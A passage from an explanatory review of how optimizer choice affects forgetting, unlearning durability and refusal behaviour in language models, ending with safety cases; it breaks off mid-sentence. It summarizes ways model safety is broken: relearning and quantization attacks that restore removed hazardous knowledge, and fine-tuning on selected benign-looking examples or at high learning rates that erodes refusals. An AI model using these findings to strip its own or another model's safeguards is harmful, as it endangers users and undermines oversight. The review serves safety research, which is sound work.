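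Li and colleagues suggest two causes for the falling ratio. As models grow at a fixed number of tokens per weight, Muon's lead over AdamW in pretraining loss shrinks, and its models forget more than AdamW's by a growing margin for the same amount of learning.

The reversal also appeared when the researchers chose pretraining learning rates for the best results after fine-tuning instead of the lowest pretraining loss. They then tried two standard ways to reduce forgetting on the 60-million-weight models. One mixes pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, and the other penalizes changes to weights that matter for pretraining. Both reduced forgetting, and on two datasets they could delay the crossover from 80 to 320 tokens per weight. AdamW still did better with large amounts of data, except on StackMathQA with the penalty, where Muon regained the lead at the largest amount.

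The results also depend on the fine-tuning task. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, using Muon in both stages clearly beat using AdamW in both stages on instruction-following and was slightly ahead on programming. It was slightly behind on mathematics, even though Muon's pretrained model had a much lower loss on mathematics before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues suspect that Muon memorizes examples before it learns the patterns in them. When they trained models on a mixture of ordinary text and text with shuffled tokens, Muon's model recalled the next token in 65% of the shuffled sequences, compared with 56% for AdamW and 33% for SGD. On ordinary text the order was reversed, though all three scored between 88% and 94%. This fits the earlier routing task, where spectral descent memorized pairs of domains and SGD learned the shared rule.

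### The margin-to-spread ratio

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how much disturbance a model's predictions can withstand. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Let h be the average amount by which the correct candidate's logit exceeds the wrong ones, and let κ be the standard deviation of the wrong logits. The margin-to-spread ratio is

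ρ = h/κ.

A lower loss doesn't imply a higher ratio ρ = h/κ. If one model gives the correct token a logit of 5 and three wrong ones logits of 1, 0 and −1, then h is 5, κ is about 0.82 and ρ is about 6.1. If a second model gives the correct token 15 and the wrong ones 9, 0 and −9, ρ is only about 2.0, even though the second model's loss is about 0.002 and the first's is about 0.027.

If random noise with standard deviation σ disturbs every logit, the average fraction of wrong candidates that stay below the correct one is at least

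ρ² / (ρ² + 1 + 2σ²/κ²).

With σ equal to κ, the bound guarantees 93% for the first model and 58% for the second. But the absolute size of the noise then differs between the two models. With equal noise, the second model would be safer, because its closest wrong candidate is 6 below the correct one, compared with 4 for the first. The ratio is therefore informative only if fine-tuning disturbs logits roughly in proportion to their spread. The bound is also weak for language models, because they have tens of thousands of candidates and an error occurs if any wrong one overtakes the correct one.

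**The one-step theorem.** To see how the optimizer affects the ratio, Li and colleagues study a single d × d matrix W that stores N facts. Each fact pairs a random key uᵢ with a random value vᵢ, and the logit of candidate j for key i is vⱼᵀWuᵢ. The data budget is γ = N/d, the number of facts per dimension. After one step from zero, gradient descent's weights are proportional to

G = Σₖ (vₖ − v̄)uₖᵀ,

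where v̄ is the average value, and exact Muon's are proportional to orth(G). When d is large and γ is large enough, the ratios are approximately

ρ(gradient descent) ≈ √(d/γ) · (1 − 1/γ)

ρ(Muon) ≈ (8/3π) · √(d/γ) · (1 − 1/(10γ)).

Dividing the first by the second gives about (3π/8)(1 − 9/(10γ)). This rises with the data budget towards 3π/8 ≈ 1.18, so gradient descent eventually has the higher margin-to-spread ratio.

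When both solutions are scaled to the same Frobenius norm, the average margin is proportional to ⟨W, G⟩, which is largest when W points along G, so gradient descent always has the larger margin. It also has a larger spread, because wrong candidates gain or lose points when their keys or values happen to overlap with those of the fact in question. Its squared spread is about 1 + 2/γ times Muon's. As the number of facts grows, the difference in spread vanishes, but gradient descent keeps its larger margin.

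In simulations with d = 512, gradient descent's ratio was 0.53 times Muon's at γ = 1/4 and 1.16 times Muon's at γ = 64, and it overtook Muon's near γ = 5. The trend persisted after 10,000 training steps.

The theorem compares Muon with gradient descent, but the language models were trained with AdamW. AdamW's first step amounts to sign descent. When the researchers replaced gradient descent with sign descent, its ratio reached only 0.93 times Muon's at γ = 64. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why AdamW in particular would overtake Muon.

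The ratio changes in the expected direction in language models. Models trained with Muon had a higher ratio than those trained with AdamW when there was little pretraining data, and a lower one when there was a lot. Across 72 models, those with higher ratios also tended to withstand more random noise in their weights, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

But noise of a given relative size raised the loss of Muon's models more than AdamW's at every model size and amount of data, including those where Muon had the higher ratio. This is better explained by a simpler account, in which Muon's models are always more fragile, but with little data their advantage in pretraining loss is large enough to compensate. More data shrinks that advantage and increases the fragility.

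### Where the studies disagree

In all three studies, AdamW is the better choice for fine-tuning AdamW-pretrained models, at least on most tasks. Their findings conflict on models pretrained with Muon.

| Study | Better for AdamW-pretrained models | Better for Muon-pretrained models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Adam | Muon | Best result on the new data |
| Liu and colleagues | AdamW | Muon | Learning-forgetting frontier |
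| Li and colleagues | AdamW | No consistent winner | Learning-forgetting frontier |

Li and colleagues compared the two fine-tuning optimizers in detail using models with 60 million weights and the GSM8K dataset. For the Muon-pretrained models, they found that the two optimizers' frontiers were close together. They conclude that the extra forgetting at large amounts of data comes from the pretrained model, regardless of the fine-tuning optimizer.

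The size of the penalty reported by Qu and colleagues, about 0.03 in loss, doesn't explain why it didn't show up on such a frontier. The penalty they found for the Adam-pretrained model was even smaller, about 0.01, and Li and colleagues did find a clear difference there. The way of measuring doesn't explain the disagreement either, because Liu and colleagues also compared frontiers and found that Muon was better for Muon-pretrained models. Differences in data, model size and Muon's settings might explain it, but nobody has tested them.

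The disagreement began with the first report of a mismatch, by the developers of Moonlight, a model pretrained with Muon. Qu and colleagues read that report as showing that a mismatch harms performance in both directions. *MuonAll* (2025) notes that the same developers found Muon on par with AdamW on a public pretrained model. Both could be true if the size of the penalty depends on the model and task, as it did for Llama 2-7B.

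Qu and colleagues' Muon model also kept its lead after fine-tuning, with a perplexity of 14.38 against 14.95 with Adam in both stages. At about 20 tokens per weight, the model should be at or past the crossover in Li and colleagues' table. But the perplexities measure only learning on the new text, Wikipedia articles, which are fairly similar to ordinary web text. Li and colleagues don't expect a reversal when the new data are close to the pretraining data, because fine-tuning is then just more pretraining.

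### Shampoo and forgetting in small networks

Pascanu and colleagues provide evidence about forgetting from two experiments with Shampoo, an older optimizer related to Muon. Like Muon, Shampoo rescales whole directions in a weight matrix, but it does this using gradients accumulated over training.

Pascanu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. Each version shuffled the pixels of the images differently. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately and stopped training on each version when the test error was lowest. After the third version, networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy across all three. Pascanu and colleagues attribute this to less forgetting, because every optimizer stopped at its best point on each version. The hidden layer also used fewer directions with Shampoo than with SGD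 or AdamW, which they think leaves more room for later tasks.

In the other experiment, a network learned to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on, with one pass through each pair. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it also kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate this difference.

Muon does not necessarily also protect earlier learning. Li and colleagues found that it did the opposite with large amounts of data, and Muon's pretrained matrices use more directions than AdamW's. Pascanu and colleagues also used one optimizer throughout each run, so their experiments didn't test switching.

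### What can we infer about a safety property?

None of these studies tested whether a model still refused harmful requests or met any other safety requirement. Engineers know that fine-tuning can remove safety behaviour, but average loss and commonsense scores are poor measures of whether it has. If refusals make up one in 10,000 tokens of the text used to measure forgetting, and fine-tuning raises the loss on those tokens by 5, enough to make refusal very unlikely, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. That is about a sixtieth of the mismatch penalty for the Muon-pretrained model. A model could therefore lose its refusals without visible forgetting, or forget a lot of general knowledge and still refuse.

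These experiments compared only two stages of training. Engineers usually teach refusals after pretraining, so a customer who fine-tunes the finished model adds at least a third. If the company pretrained with Muon and taught refusals with AdamW, it is unclear which optimizer the customer should match. The explanation based on layer inputs suggests Muon, because pretraining did most to shape those inputs, but the experiments did not test this.

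The results do support some weaker conclusions. A safety test on the pretrained model, or a proof about how it was trained, doesn't cover the fine-tuned model. Switching an AdamW-pretrained model to Muon is a reason to repeat safety tests, since that combination often learned less and forgot more. Repeating them also makes sense when the optimizer stays the same, because Llama lost 6.7 points on the commonsense benchmarks even with Adam in both stages. A lower pretraining loss is not evidence that a safety property will last longer.

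To find out whether an optimizer mismatch harms safety in particular, researchers could give one model safety training and then fine-tune copies of it on a harmless task with different optimizers. They would have to compare refusals at equal levels of performance on the new task, or an optimizer could look safer only because it had changed the model less.

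## Do safety properties of language models depend on how they were trained?

Engineers can make a language model's safety properties much stronger or weaker by changing how they train it. It is less clear whether the optimizer or the learning rate is itself responsible, because the runs researchers compare usually differ in other ways too, such as how far the weights moved. Some of the most direct evidence about optimizers comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge or a capability from a model. Researchers have also studied how the learning rate and batch size of ordinary fine-tuning affect how often a model answers harmful requests.

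### Removing knowledge with different optimizers

Developers may want a model to lose copyrighted books, personal data or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. They assemble a forget set of material to remove and a retain set that stands for what the model should keep, then minimize

forget loss + λ × retain loss,

where λ sets the balance. In gradient difference (GradDiff), the forget loss is the ordinary prediction loss with its sign reversed, so training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of answers to avoid. With either loss, the engineer still has to choose an optimizer.

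Unlearning is often easy to undo. Relearning, which is a little further training on examples from the forget set, can bring the knowledge back. So can quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory. A claim that a model has lost some dangerous knowledge therefore means little unless the removal survives both.

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, tested whether the optimizer affects how long removal lasts. They rank optimizers by "grade", meaning how much information about the loss an optimizer uses. Sophia, a second-order method, uses estimates of curvature. Adam uses gradients. A zeroth-order method uses only values of the loss, and estimates the gradient by moving all the weights a small distance μ along a random direction u and then the same distance backwards:

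ĝ = u · [L(θ + μu) − L(θ − μu)] / 2μ

It averages this over several directions. An optimizer's grade also falls if it rounds its steps, as signSGD and signAdam do by keeping only the sign of each entry. Lang and colleagues built a hybrid that alternates between Adam and a zeroth-order method, switching every 20 steps in most experiments and ending on the zeroth-order method.

One experiment used NPO to remove the Harry Potter books from a model with 7 billion weights. The table gives scores out of 100 for word-for-word recall of the books, knowledge of their content, and knowledge the model should have kept. The rounding kept 4 bits per weight, and the relearning attack lasted 100 steps.

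| Optimizer | Recall, before and after rounding | Knowledge to forget, before and after attack | Knowledge to keep, before and after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Adam | 0 → 48.5 | 0 → 34.8 | 53.7 → 51.0 |
| SignSGD | 0 → 15.6 | 0 → 20.6 | 44.5 → 42.0 |
| SignAdam | 0 → 30.7 | 0 → 25.8 | 35.9 → 52.5 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7 → 16.2 | 23.9 → 16.4 | 36.6 → 21.1 |
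| Hybrid | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 54.8 → 38.5 |

Adam removed the books completely by both measures, but the attack brought the knowledge score back to 34.8. The original model scored only 36.8 under attack, so the attack undid almost all of the removal. The hybrid kept both scores at zero.

The zeroth-order method removed less to begin with, and its scores fell further after the attack. The attack seems to have damaged this model in general, since the model lost 42% of its score on the knowledge it should have kept and 31% of its score on the books. The drop on the books may therefore not be a sign of durable removal. General damage explains the hybrid's result less well, because its model still scored 38.5 on the retained knowledge while scoring zero on the books.

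The hybrid did less well at removing BBC news articles from another model. With GradDiff, relearning raised the knowledge score from 25.7 to 40.0 for the hybrid and from 30.9 to 48.2 for Adam. In Lang and colleagues' tests of removing hazardous biology knowledge and facts about invented authors, the zeroth-order method and the hybrid both resisted relearning better than Adam. Sophia, the highest-grade optimizer, did worst when the researchers rounded the weights.

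Lang and colleagues did not test Muon, and it is hard to say what the ranking predicts for it. Muon's orthogonalization discards information, as taking signs does, so Muon could count as a downgrade. But unlike Adam, Muon also treats each weight matrix as a whole.

### Flattening the forget loss

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, kept the ordinary optimizer but changed where it measures the gradient. Their method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low even after the worst small disturbance. Applied to unlearning, the problem becomes

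minimize over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of forget loss(θ + δ) + λ × retain loss(θ).

The disturbance δ represents a change that relearning might make to the weights. To find it, SAM takes a step of length ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest. It computes the gradient of the forget loss at that point and uses it to update the original weights. To a first approximation, this adds ρ times the length of the gradient to the forget loss, which pushes training towards flat regions.

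A flat forget loss might help because it slows relearning, although it does not prevent it. In a model with a single weight x and forget loss ½ax², someone who wants to undo the removal can raise the loss by gradient ascent, which multiplies x by 1 + ηa at each step, where η is the learning rate and a is the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.01, x becomes ten times larger in 13 steps if the curvature is 20, and in 117 steps if it is 2.

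The main experiment removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, a public model with 7 billion weights. The test questions have four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

| Accuracy on hazardous questions | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 26% | 26% |
| After relearning on 20 examples | 43% | 30% |
| After relearning on 40 examples | 61% | 50% |
| After relearning on 60 examples | 63% | 55% |
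| After three passes through 20 examples | 63% | 41% |

SAM also helped with GradDiff, lowering accuracy after relearning on 20 examples from 55% to 35%. It helped much less with RMU, which changes only three of the model's 32 layers; there, accuracy fell from 61% to 58%. Fan and colleagues suggest that relearning can change all the layers, so smoothing the loss with respect to a few of them does not protect the others.

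The size of the disturbance, ρ, also matters. In the experiment on removing the Harry Potter books, a ρ of 0.01 lowered word-for-word recall after relearning from 67.5 to 58.4. A ρ of 0.001 did not lower recall, and a ρ of 0.1 lowered it to 53.0 but also cut the retained knowledge by about a third.

### What makes removal durable?

The two papers' explanations overlap. Lang and colleagues point out that a zeroth-order method, on average, follows the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average of L(θ + μu) over random directions u. Like SAM, the method therefore favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

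But averaging over random directions is a much weaker form of smoothing than guarding against the worst one. Near a minimum, a disturbance of length ρ raises the loss by ½ρ² times the sharpness if it is along the steepest direction, but on average by only ½ρ² times the mean curvature over all directions if its direction is random. If just one direction out of 7 billion is steep, the average increase is 7 billion times smaller than the worst one. From smoothing alone, we would therefore expect SAM to beat the zeroth-order methods, but in the Harry Potter experiment the knowledge score after relearning was 22.5 with SAM and zero with the hybrid.

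Lang and colleagues also tried a gradient-based optimizer that smooths the loss with random disturbances. It scored 23.4 on the same test, which is better than Adam's 34.8 but much worse than the hybrid, so something other than smoothing probably contributed to the hybrid's success.

They suggest that zeroth-order methods reach a different basin, a separate low-loss region. To test this, they mixed the weights of two unlearned models in varying proportions. Mixtures of an Adam model with a signSGD or signAdam model forgot and retained about as much as the two original models, so these optimizers had apparently reached the same basin. Mixtures that included a zeroth-order model failed to match the originals in this way. This supports their suggestion but doesn't show that the different basin makes removal durable. Models whose weights are far apart are also less likely to mix well, whatever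 the reason for the distance.

Models trained with sign-based optimizers withstand quantization better than models trained with Adam, and a different basin can't explain why. Lang and colleagues propose that rounding the steps makes training tolerant of noise, because a slightly disturbed value still rounds to the same result. This is not very convincing, because signAdam rounds the steps, whereas quantization later disturbs the weights.

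A simpler explanation is how far unlearning moves the weights. Suppose quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.01. If unlearning moved each weight by 0.001, rounding would erase about nine in ten of the changes, because those weights would still round to the same value as before. If it moved each weight by 0.005, rounding would erase about half. Earlier work found that a higher learning rate makes unlearning more resistant to quantization.

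In the experiments on hazardous knowledge, the gradient-based optimizers ran for 150 steps, with learning rates of up to 10⁻⁵ for NPO. The zeroth-order and hybrid runs lasted up to 400 steps, with rates of up to 5 × 10⁻⁵. The number of steps times the learning rate gives a rough limit on how far an adaptive optimizer can move a weight, which is 0.0015 for the NPO runs and 0.02 for the zeroth-order and hybrid runs. Some of the hybrid's advantage may therefore come from moving the weights further, and Adam might do better with the same settings.

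The SAM experiment is less open to this objection. Fan and colleagues used the same number of steps and the same range of learning rates with and without SAM. Before relearning, the two models were equally accurate on the hazardous questions and scored similarly on a standard test of general knowledge (44% and 42%). Flatness is therefore the better supported of the two explanations, although it explains a smaller effect.

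Neither paper varied the optimizer used for relearning. An attacker or customer can use any optimizer, so a guarantee of durable removal would have to hold for their choice as well as the developer's.

### Safety after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if the data is harmless. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that the model answers.

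Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) show in *Unforgotten Safety* that how safe a model remains after fine-tuning at a given learning rate depends heavily on the task. They gave Llama 2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned copies on three harmless datasets, all with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 5. The attack success rate was 66.0% after school mathematics, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after classifying film reviews.

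Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three public chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights on seven harmless tasks, at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. All three models lost substantially more safety at the higher rate on most tasks. At that rate, the attack success rate after fine-tuning averaged 20% for Llama 3, 19% for Qwen2.5 and 79% for Mistral. Mistral was already unsafe before fine-tuning, when it answered 65.5% of the requests in one of the three test sets, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen2.5. Mistral also lost a lot of safety at the lower rate.

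The higher rate also usually made the models better at their new task. A customer who tunes the learning rate for accuracy alone will therefore tend to choose the less safe setting without knowing it. Zhang and colleagues think earlier work underestimated the danger of fine-tuning on harmless data because it used low learning rates and models that were safer to begin with.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, studied a worse case, in which someone picks harmless-looking examples to weaken a model's safety. GPT-4 rated answers to 330 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. Llama 2-7B-Chat averaged 1.18 before fine-tuning, 1.21 after fine-tuning on 100 random examples from a public dataset, and 3.71 after fine-tuning on 100 chosen ones. With the chosen examples, harmfulness rose with the learning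 rate up to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, then levelled off. Guan and colleagues conclude that a low learning rate could be a simple and effective precaution.

Batch size had a less regular effect. When the model trained only on the chosen examples, harmfulness was highest at batch sizes between 10 and 20. When these examples made up 1% of a larger dataset, smaller batches made the model more harmful. The second result could be due to the number of steps, because for a fixed number of passes through the data, halving the batch size doubles the number of steps, and the weights can move further. But then the smallest batches should also have produced the most harmful model when it trained only on the chosen examples, and they didn't.

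### Did the weights move further, or in a worse direction?

A higher learning rate could reduce safety simply by moving the weights further from where safety training left them. Or it could lead to a different kind of solution that is less safe even at the same distance. Write Δ for the total change in the weights during fine-tuning and S for the loss on safety examples, such as refusals of harmful requests. For small changes,

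change in S ≈ ‖∇S‖ × ‖Δ‖ × cos φ,

where φ is the angle between Δ and the direction in which S rises fastest. The simpler account is that the learning rate affects only the distance ‖Δ‖. A direct effect of the training regime would change the angle. (Real fine-tuning may go too far for this approximation, but the distinction still applies.)

The angle clearly matters, because safety varies a lot between runs with the same learning rate. Zhang and colleagues mixed about 1% of safety examples into the fine-tuning data and kept the learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴. For Llama 3, the average attack success rate was 7.5% when the safety examples were chosen at random from one safety dataset and 59.2% when they came from another. The weights are very unlikely to have moved several times further in one case than in the other, since 99% of the data and all the settings were the same. Distance was also a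 poor predictor of how much pretrained knowledge models forgot.

Changing the update rule can have an equally large effect. One method that Alssum and colleagues tested, called A-GEM, compares the gradient g of the new task with the gradient s on stored safety examples. If the two conflict, so that ⟨g, s⟩ is negative, it replaces g with

g − (⟨g, s⟩ / ‖s‖²) s,

which removes the part of the step that would raise the safety loss. If the cosine between g and s is −0.3, the new gradient is only about 5% shorter than the old one. Yet A-GEM lowered the attack success rate after mathematics training from 66.0% to 0.9%, and the share of mathematics problems solved fell only from 24.8% to 22.6%. Another method penalized changes to the weights that mattered most for safety, and it left the attack success rate at 44.8%. Controlling the direction worked much better than restricting the distance, although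 A-GEM also had the advantage of seeing 250 safety examples during fine-tuning.

None of this shows that the learning rate itself changes the angle. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the higher rate was ten times the lower one. If both runs lasted for one pass through the data, and the steps were small enough to approximate gradient flow, the higher-rate run trained the model about as much as ten passes at the lower rate would have. We would expect longer training alone to produce both its lower safety and its higher accuracy. The levelling-off that Guan and colleagues observed also fits this explanation if there is a limit to how harmful the model can become.

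The learning rate could still affect safety directly, since large rates rule out sharp minimizers and the flatter ones that remain may behave differently. One could test this by training at the lower rate for ten passes and comparing the two runs at the same training loss. If they are equally safe, distance is probably enough to explain the difference, and an engineer could get the same protection by stopping a fast run early.

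### What a convincing comparison needs

A fair test of whether an optimizer or setting affects safety needs four things.

- **Equal training loss.** Otherwise one model may be safer only because it has learned less. For unlearning, both the forget loss and the retain loss should match.
- **Equal tuning effort.** If random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 4.6 points, while the best of two will beat it by only 1.7. An optimizer that gets more attempts can look better through luck.
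- **Several seeds.** Researchers have to repeat the training whose effect they are testing. Repeating only a later attack on one trained model doesn't show whether a second model would be equally safe.
- **A safety measure fixed beforehand.** With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real.

| Study | Equal training loss? | Equal tuning? | Repeated runs? |
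|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | No, the zeroth-order method removed less | No, different rates and mostly more steps | None reported |
| Fan and colleagues | Nearly, by accuracy before relearning | Nearly, but SAM had one more setting to tune | Five relearning trials |
| Zhang and colleagues | No, the higher rate fit the tasks better | Same settings apart from the rate | None reported |
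| Guan and colleagues | Not matched across settings | Not a comparison of tuned methods | Three in the main experiment |
| Alssum and colleagues | Roughly, by task accuracy | Same basic settings for every method | None reported |

The SAM experiment comes closest to meeting the standard, but its five trials varied only the examples used for relearning, so they don't show how much unlearning varies from run to run. The three runs by Guan and colleagues give some idea of how much fine-tuning results vary. Standard deviations were between 0.08 and 0.29 on their five-point scale, so the rise from 1.21 to 3.71 is real, but a difference of 0.3 between two batch sizes might be noise.

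All five studies used public benchmarks, which limits but does not eliminate researchers' freedom to pick a flattering measure. A single benchmark can also mislead, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Alssum and colleagues checked for excessive refusal in runs where a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful. Their preferred method reduced the attack success rate from 76.7% to 2.3%, but the model also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that merely looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% after standard fine-tuning. A measure chosen in advance should therefore count both successful attacks and refusals of harmless requests.

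The gap between Adam and the hybrid optimizer on the Harry Potter books is probably too large to be due to chance, but differences in learning rate and number of steps could plausibly explain it. Rerunning Adam with the hybrid's settings would be an easy way to check.

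## Can a guarantee be made to survive a change of optimizer?

Engineers can try to make a safety guarantee less dependent on the optimizer in five ways. They can write the preference they want into the loss, prove the result for many optimizers at once, bound how far a new optimizer's solution lies from the old one's, gather the evidence again after every change, or check the finished model however it was trained. Each method works in small examples but has problems with large language models. Some researchers prefer to keep the dependence and use it.

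### Write the preference into the loss

Implicit bias matters because more than one solution can fit the training data perfectly. If engineers add a term to the loss that ranks these solutions, only one minimizer may remain, and every optimizer that converges to the minimum will reach it.

Suppose we add 0.05(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss in the two-weight model from the first section. The only minimizer is then about (5.88, 2.94). The output on (0, 1) is 2.94, below the limit of 4, whichever optimizer we use and wherever training starts. The added term also causes a small training error, because the output on the training input is now 14.7 instead of 15.

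Weight decay does the same thing for plain gradient descent. But AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step, unaffected by its gradient rescaling, and engineers usually do the same with Muon. The preference for small weights is then part of the update, and each optimizer combines it with its own bias. The table shows the output on (0, 1) after long training with a learning rate that shrinks enough for the weights to settle, ignoring Adam's ε.

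| Preference for small weights | Start | Gradient descent | Muon | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| None | (0, 5) | 7 | 7 | 8.3 |
| Penalty in the loss | Either | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Weight decay of 0.1 in the update | Either | 2.94 | 3 | 5 |

Both forms remove the effect of pretraining, but only the penalty in the loss removes the effect of the optimizer.

With neural networks, a penalty may leave several separate minima. For example, if we penalize the size of the weights in the classifier with outputs a³x₁ + b³x₂, both of its competing solutions remain local minima, so the optimizer and the starting point can still determine which one training reaches.

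The engineers also have to know which property to write down, and small weights are not a safety property. They could instead add examples of the behaviour they want. In the toy model, one extra example, (0, 1) with answer 3, is enough to determine the weights. In a large network, extra examples fix the outputs on those inputs but don't guarantee the outputs on any others. The *DataRx* experiments showed that the choice of examples also matters a great deal.

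Some biases may have no good equivalent in the loss. Pascanu and colleagues cite work by Fort and others, who found that an explicit penalty that ignores gradients cannot easily replace the regularizing effect of an optimizer. Their own example is Power-propagation, a method that keeps most weights near zero so that engineers can delete them. It writes each weight as θ = φ|φ|^(α−1), with α above 1, and trains φ. For small steps, this amounts to gradient descent on θ with each weight's gradient multiplied by a number proportional to

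|θ|^(2 − 2/α).

With α = 2, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Training therefore leaves small weights alone unless there is no other way to lower the loss.

Pascanu and colleagues point out that power-propagation loses much of its effect under ordinary Adam. The diagonal network from the section on learning rates shows why. Its coefficients are squared weights, and under gradient flow its output on (0, 1) was about 0.3. Adam makes the two weights grow equally, so both coefficients end at 5 and the output is also 5. Writing a preference into the form of the model is therefore much less robust than writing it into the loss.

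### Prove it for a whole family of optimizers

A theorem can leave the norm as a parameter, as the margin results for steepest descent do. Someone who switches optimizers can then substitute the new optimizer's norm to find which margin training favours.

Gronich and Vardi extended this family by showing that an optimizer need only approximate steepest descent, provided that the approximation becomes good enough late in training. The family now includes methods with momentum and combinations that apply different rules to different weights. Not every optimizer qualifies, however. Adam needed a separate argument, and Shampoo is spectral descent only when its accumulation of past gradients is switched off, whereas in normal use it is left on.

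A theorem of this kind identifies the solution for each norm but doesn't show that all these solutions are safe, so we still have to prove the safety property for every norm in the family. For linear classifiers, we can do this for resistance to attacks. If A is the only training matrix, no attack with a Frobenius norm below 2.8 succeeds, whether the classifier was trained with gradient descent, idealized Adam or exact Muon. That bound is only about a tenth smaller than the one we could guarantee for gradient descent alone.

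The loss is much greater for large matrices. The Frobenius norm of an n × n matrix is at most √n times its spectral norm and at most n times its largest entry, so exact Muon's solution keeps at least 1/√n of the largest possible Frobenius margin, and idealized Adam's keeps at least 1/n. For n = 4,096, these fractions are 1/64 and 1/4,096. The fractions may be much higher for typical data, but they come close to these limits for data with one dominant direction or one dominant entry.

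Batch size, the approximation of orth and the learning-rate schedule can also change, so they would have to become parameters along with the norm. The theorem's assumptions already exclude transformers.

### Bound how far the solution moves

Suppose a company has shown that a model's safety score exceeds its threshold by m. Suppose also that the score changes by at most K per unit of distance between two settings of the weights. If a new optimizer's solution lies within a distance d of the old one, its score exceeds the threshold by at least

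m − Kd.

With m = 0.5 and K = 2, a shift of 0.2 can lower the score by at most 0.4, so the guarantee survives. A shift of 0.3 could lower it by up to 0.6, so the bound no longer guarantees safety, though the new model may still be safe. The guarantee survives any shift smaller than 0.25.

In the toy model, the output on (0, 1) is w₂, so K = 1, and gradient descent's solution (6, 3) gives an output 1 below the limit. Adam's solution (5, 5) is about 2.2 away from it, too far for the bound to guarantee safety, and its output of 5 breaks the limit. The perfect fit (7.5, 0) is further away, at about 3.4, but its output of 0 is safe.

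The hard part is bounding d before the second model is trained. (Afterwards, one could simply test that model.) This is possible if the loss has curvature of at least μ in every direction, because a run that ends within δ of the lowest loss is then within √(2δ/μ) of the minimizer. The toy loss with the penalty has μ = 0.1, so two runs that each stop within 0.0005 of the lowest loss are at most 0.1 from the minimizer and 0.2 from each other. Without the penalty, the curvature is zero along the line of perfect fits, so the distance between the runs has no bound.

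Large networks are like the toy model without the penalty, and they may also have many separate valleys. Pascanu and colleagues mention evidence that a network jumps between valleys during a short early stage and then stays in a roughly convex region. If so, the effect of switching optimizers should be easier to bound late in a run than at the start, but nobody has derived a usable bound from this.

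One could instead follow two runs step by step and add up the differences. The summable-perturbation lemma uses this approach for approximate Muon, but it relies on a convex loss. Where the loss curves downwards, gradient descent steps can widen the gap between the runs. If each step widens it by 0.1%, the gap grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 steps.

The size of the network adds to the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, so two versions whose weights typically differ by 0.00000016 are 0.2 apart. The constant K may also be enormous. If each of 60 layers can magnify a disturbance 1.5 times, together they magnify it nearly 40 billion times in the worst case. Real disturbances probably grow far less, but a proof has to cover the worst case unless it can rule that case out.

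Distance between weights is also a poor measure of distance between behaviours. If we swap two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, the weights may move a long way while the network computes the same function. When classifiers are trained on separable data, their weights grow without limit, so the weights from two runs can point in the same direction and still be far apart because one run trained for longer. For homogeneous networks we can compare directions instead, but transformers are not homogeneous.

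### Fix the recipe and repeat the evidence

A company can avoid these mathematical problems by treating its evidence as valid for one exact training recipe and gathering new evidence after any change. The recipe has to include every setting shown to matter in earlier sections. This approach needs no new theory, and it works for properties that nobody can define mathematically.

It is expensive, though, and a company can't do the work in advance, because ten settings with two options each give 1,024 training recipes. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI accidentally changed its training, then reran training for one affected model to check a safety measure but didn't do so for another.

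The practical alternative is to gather evidence from smaller runs. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training to look for more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This precaution is sensible, but it assumes that what holds in the small runs also holds in the large one, and the increase in scale is itself a change of training regime.

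Safety cases could state explicitly which optimizer or training regime a guarantee assumes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. By this definition, a safety case for one training context doesn't automatically cover another.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*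 notes, and leave out deployment.

The blog post thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, outlines what the documentation should contain:

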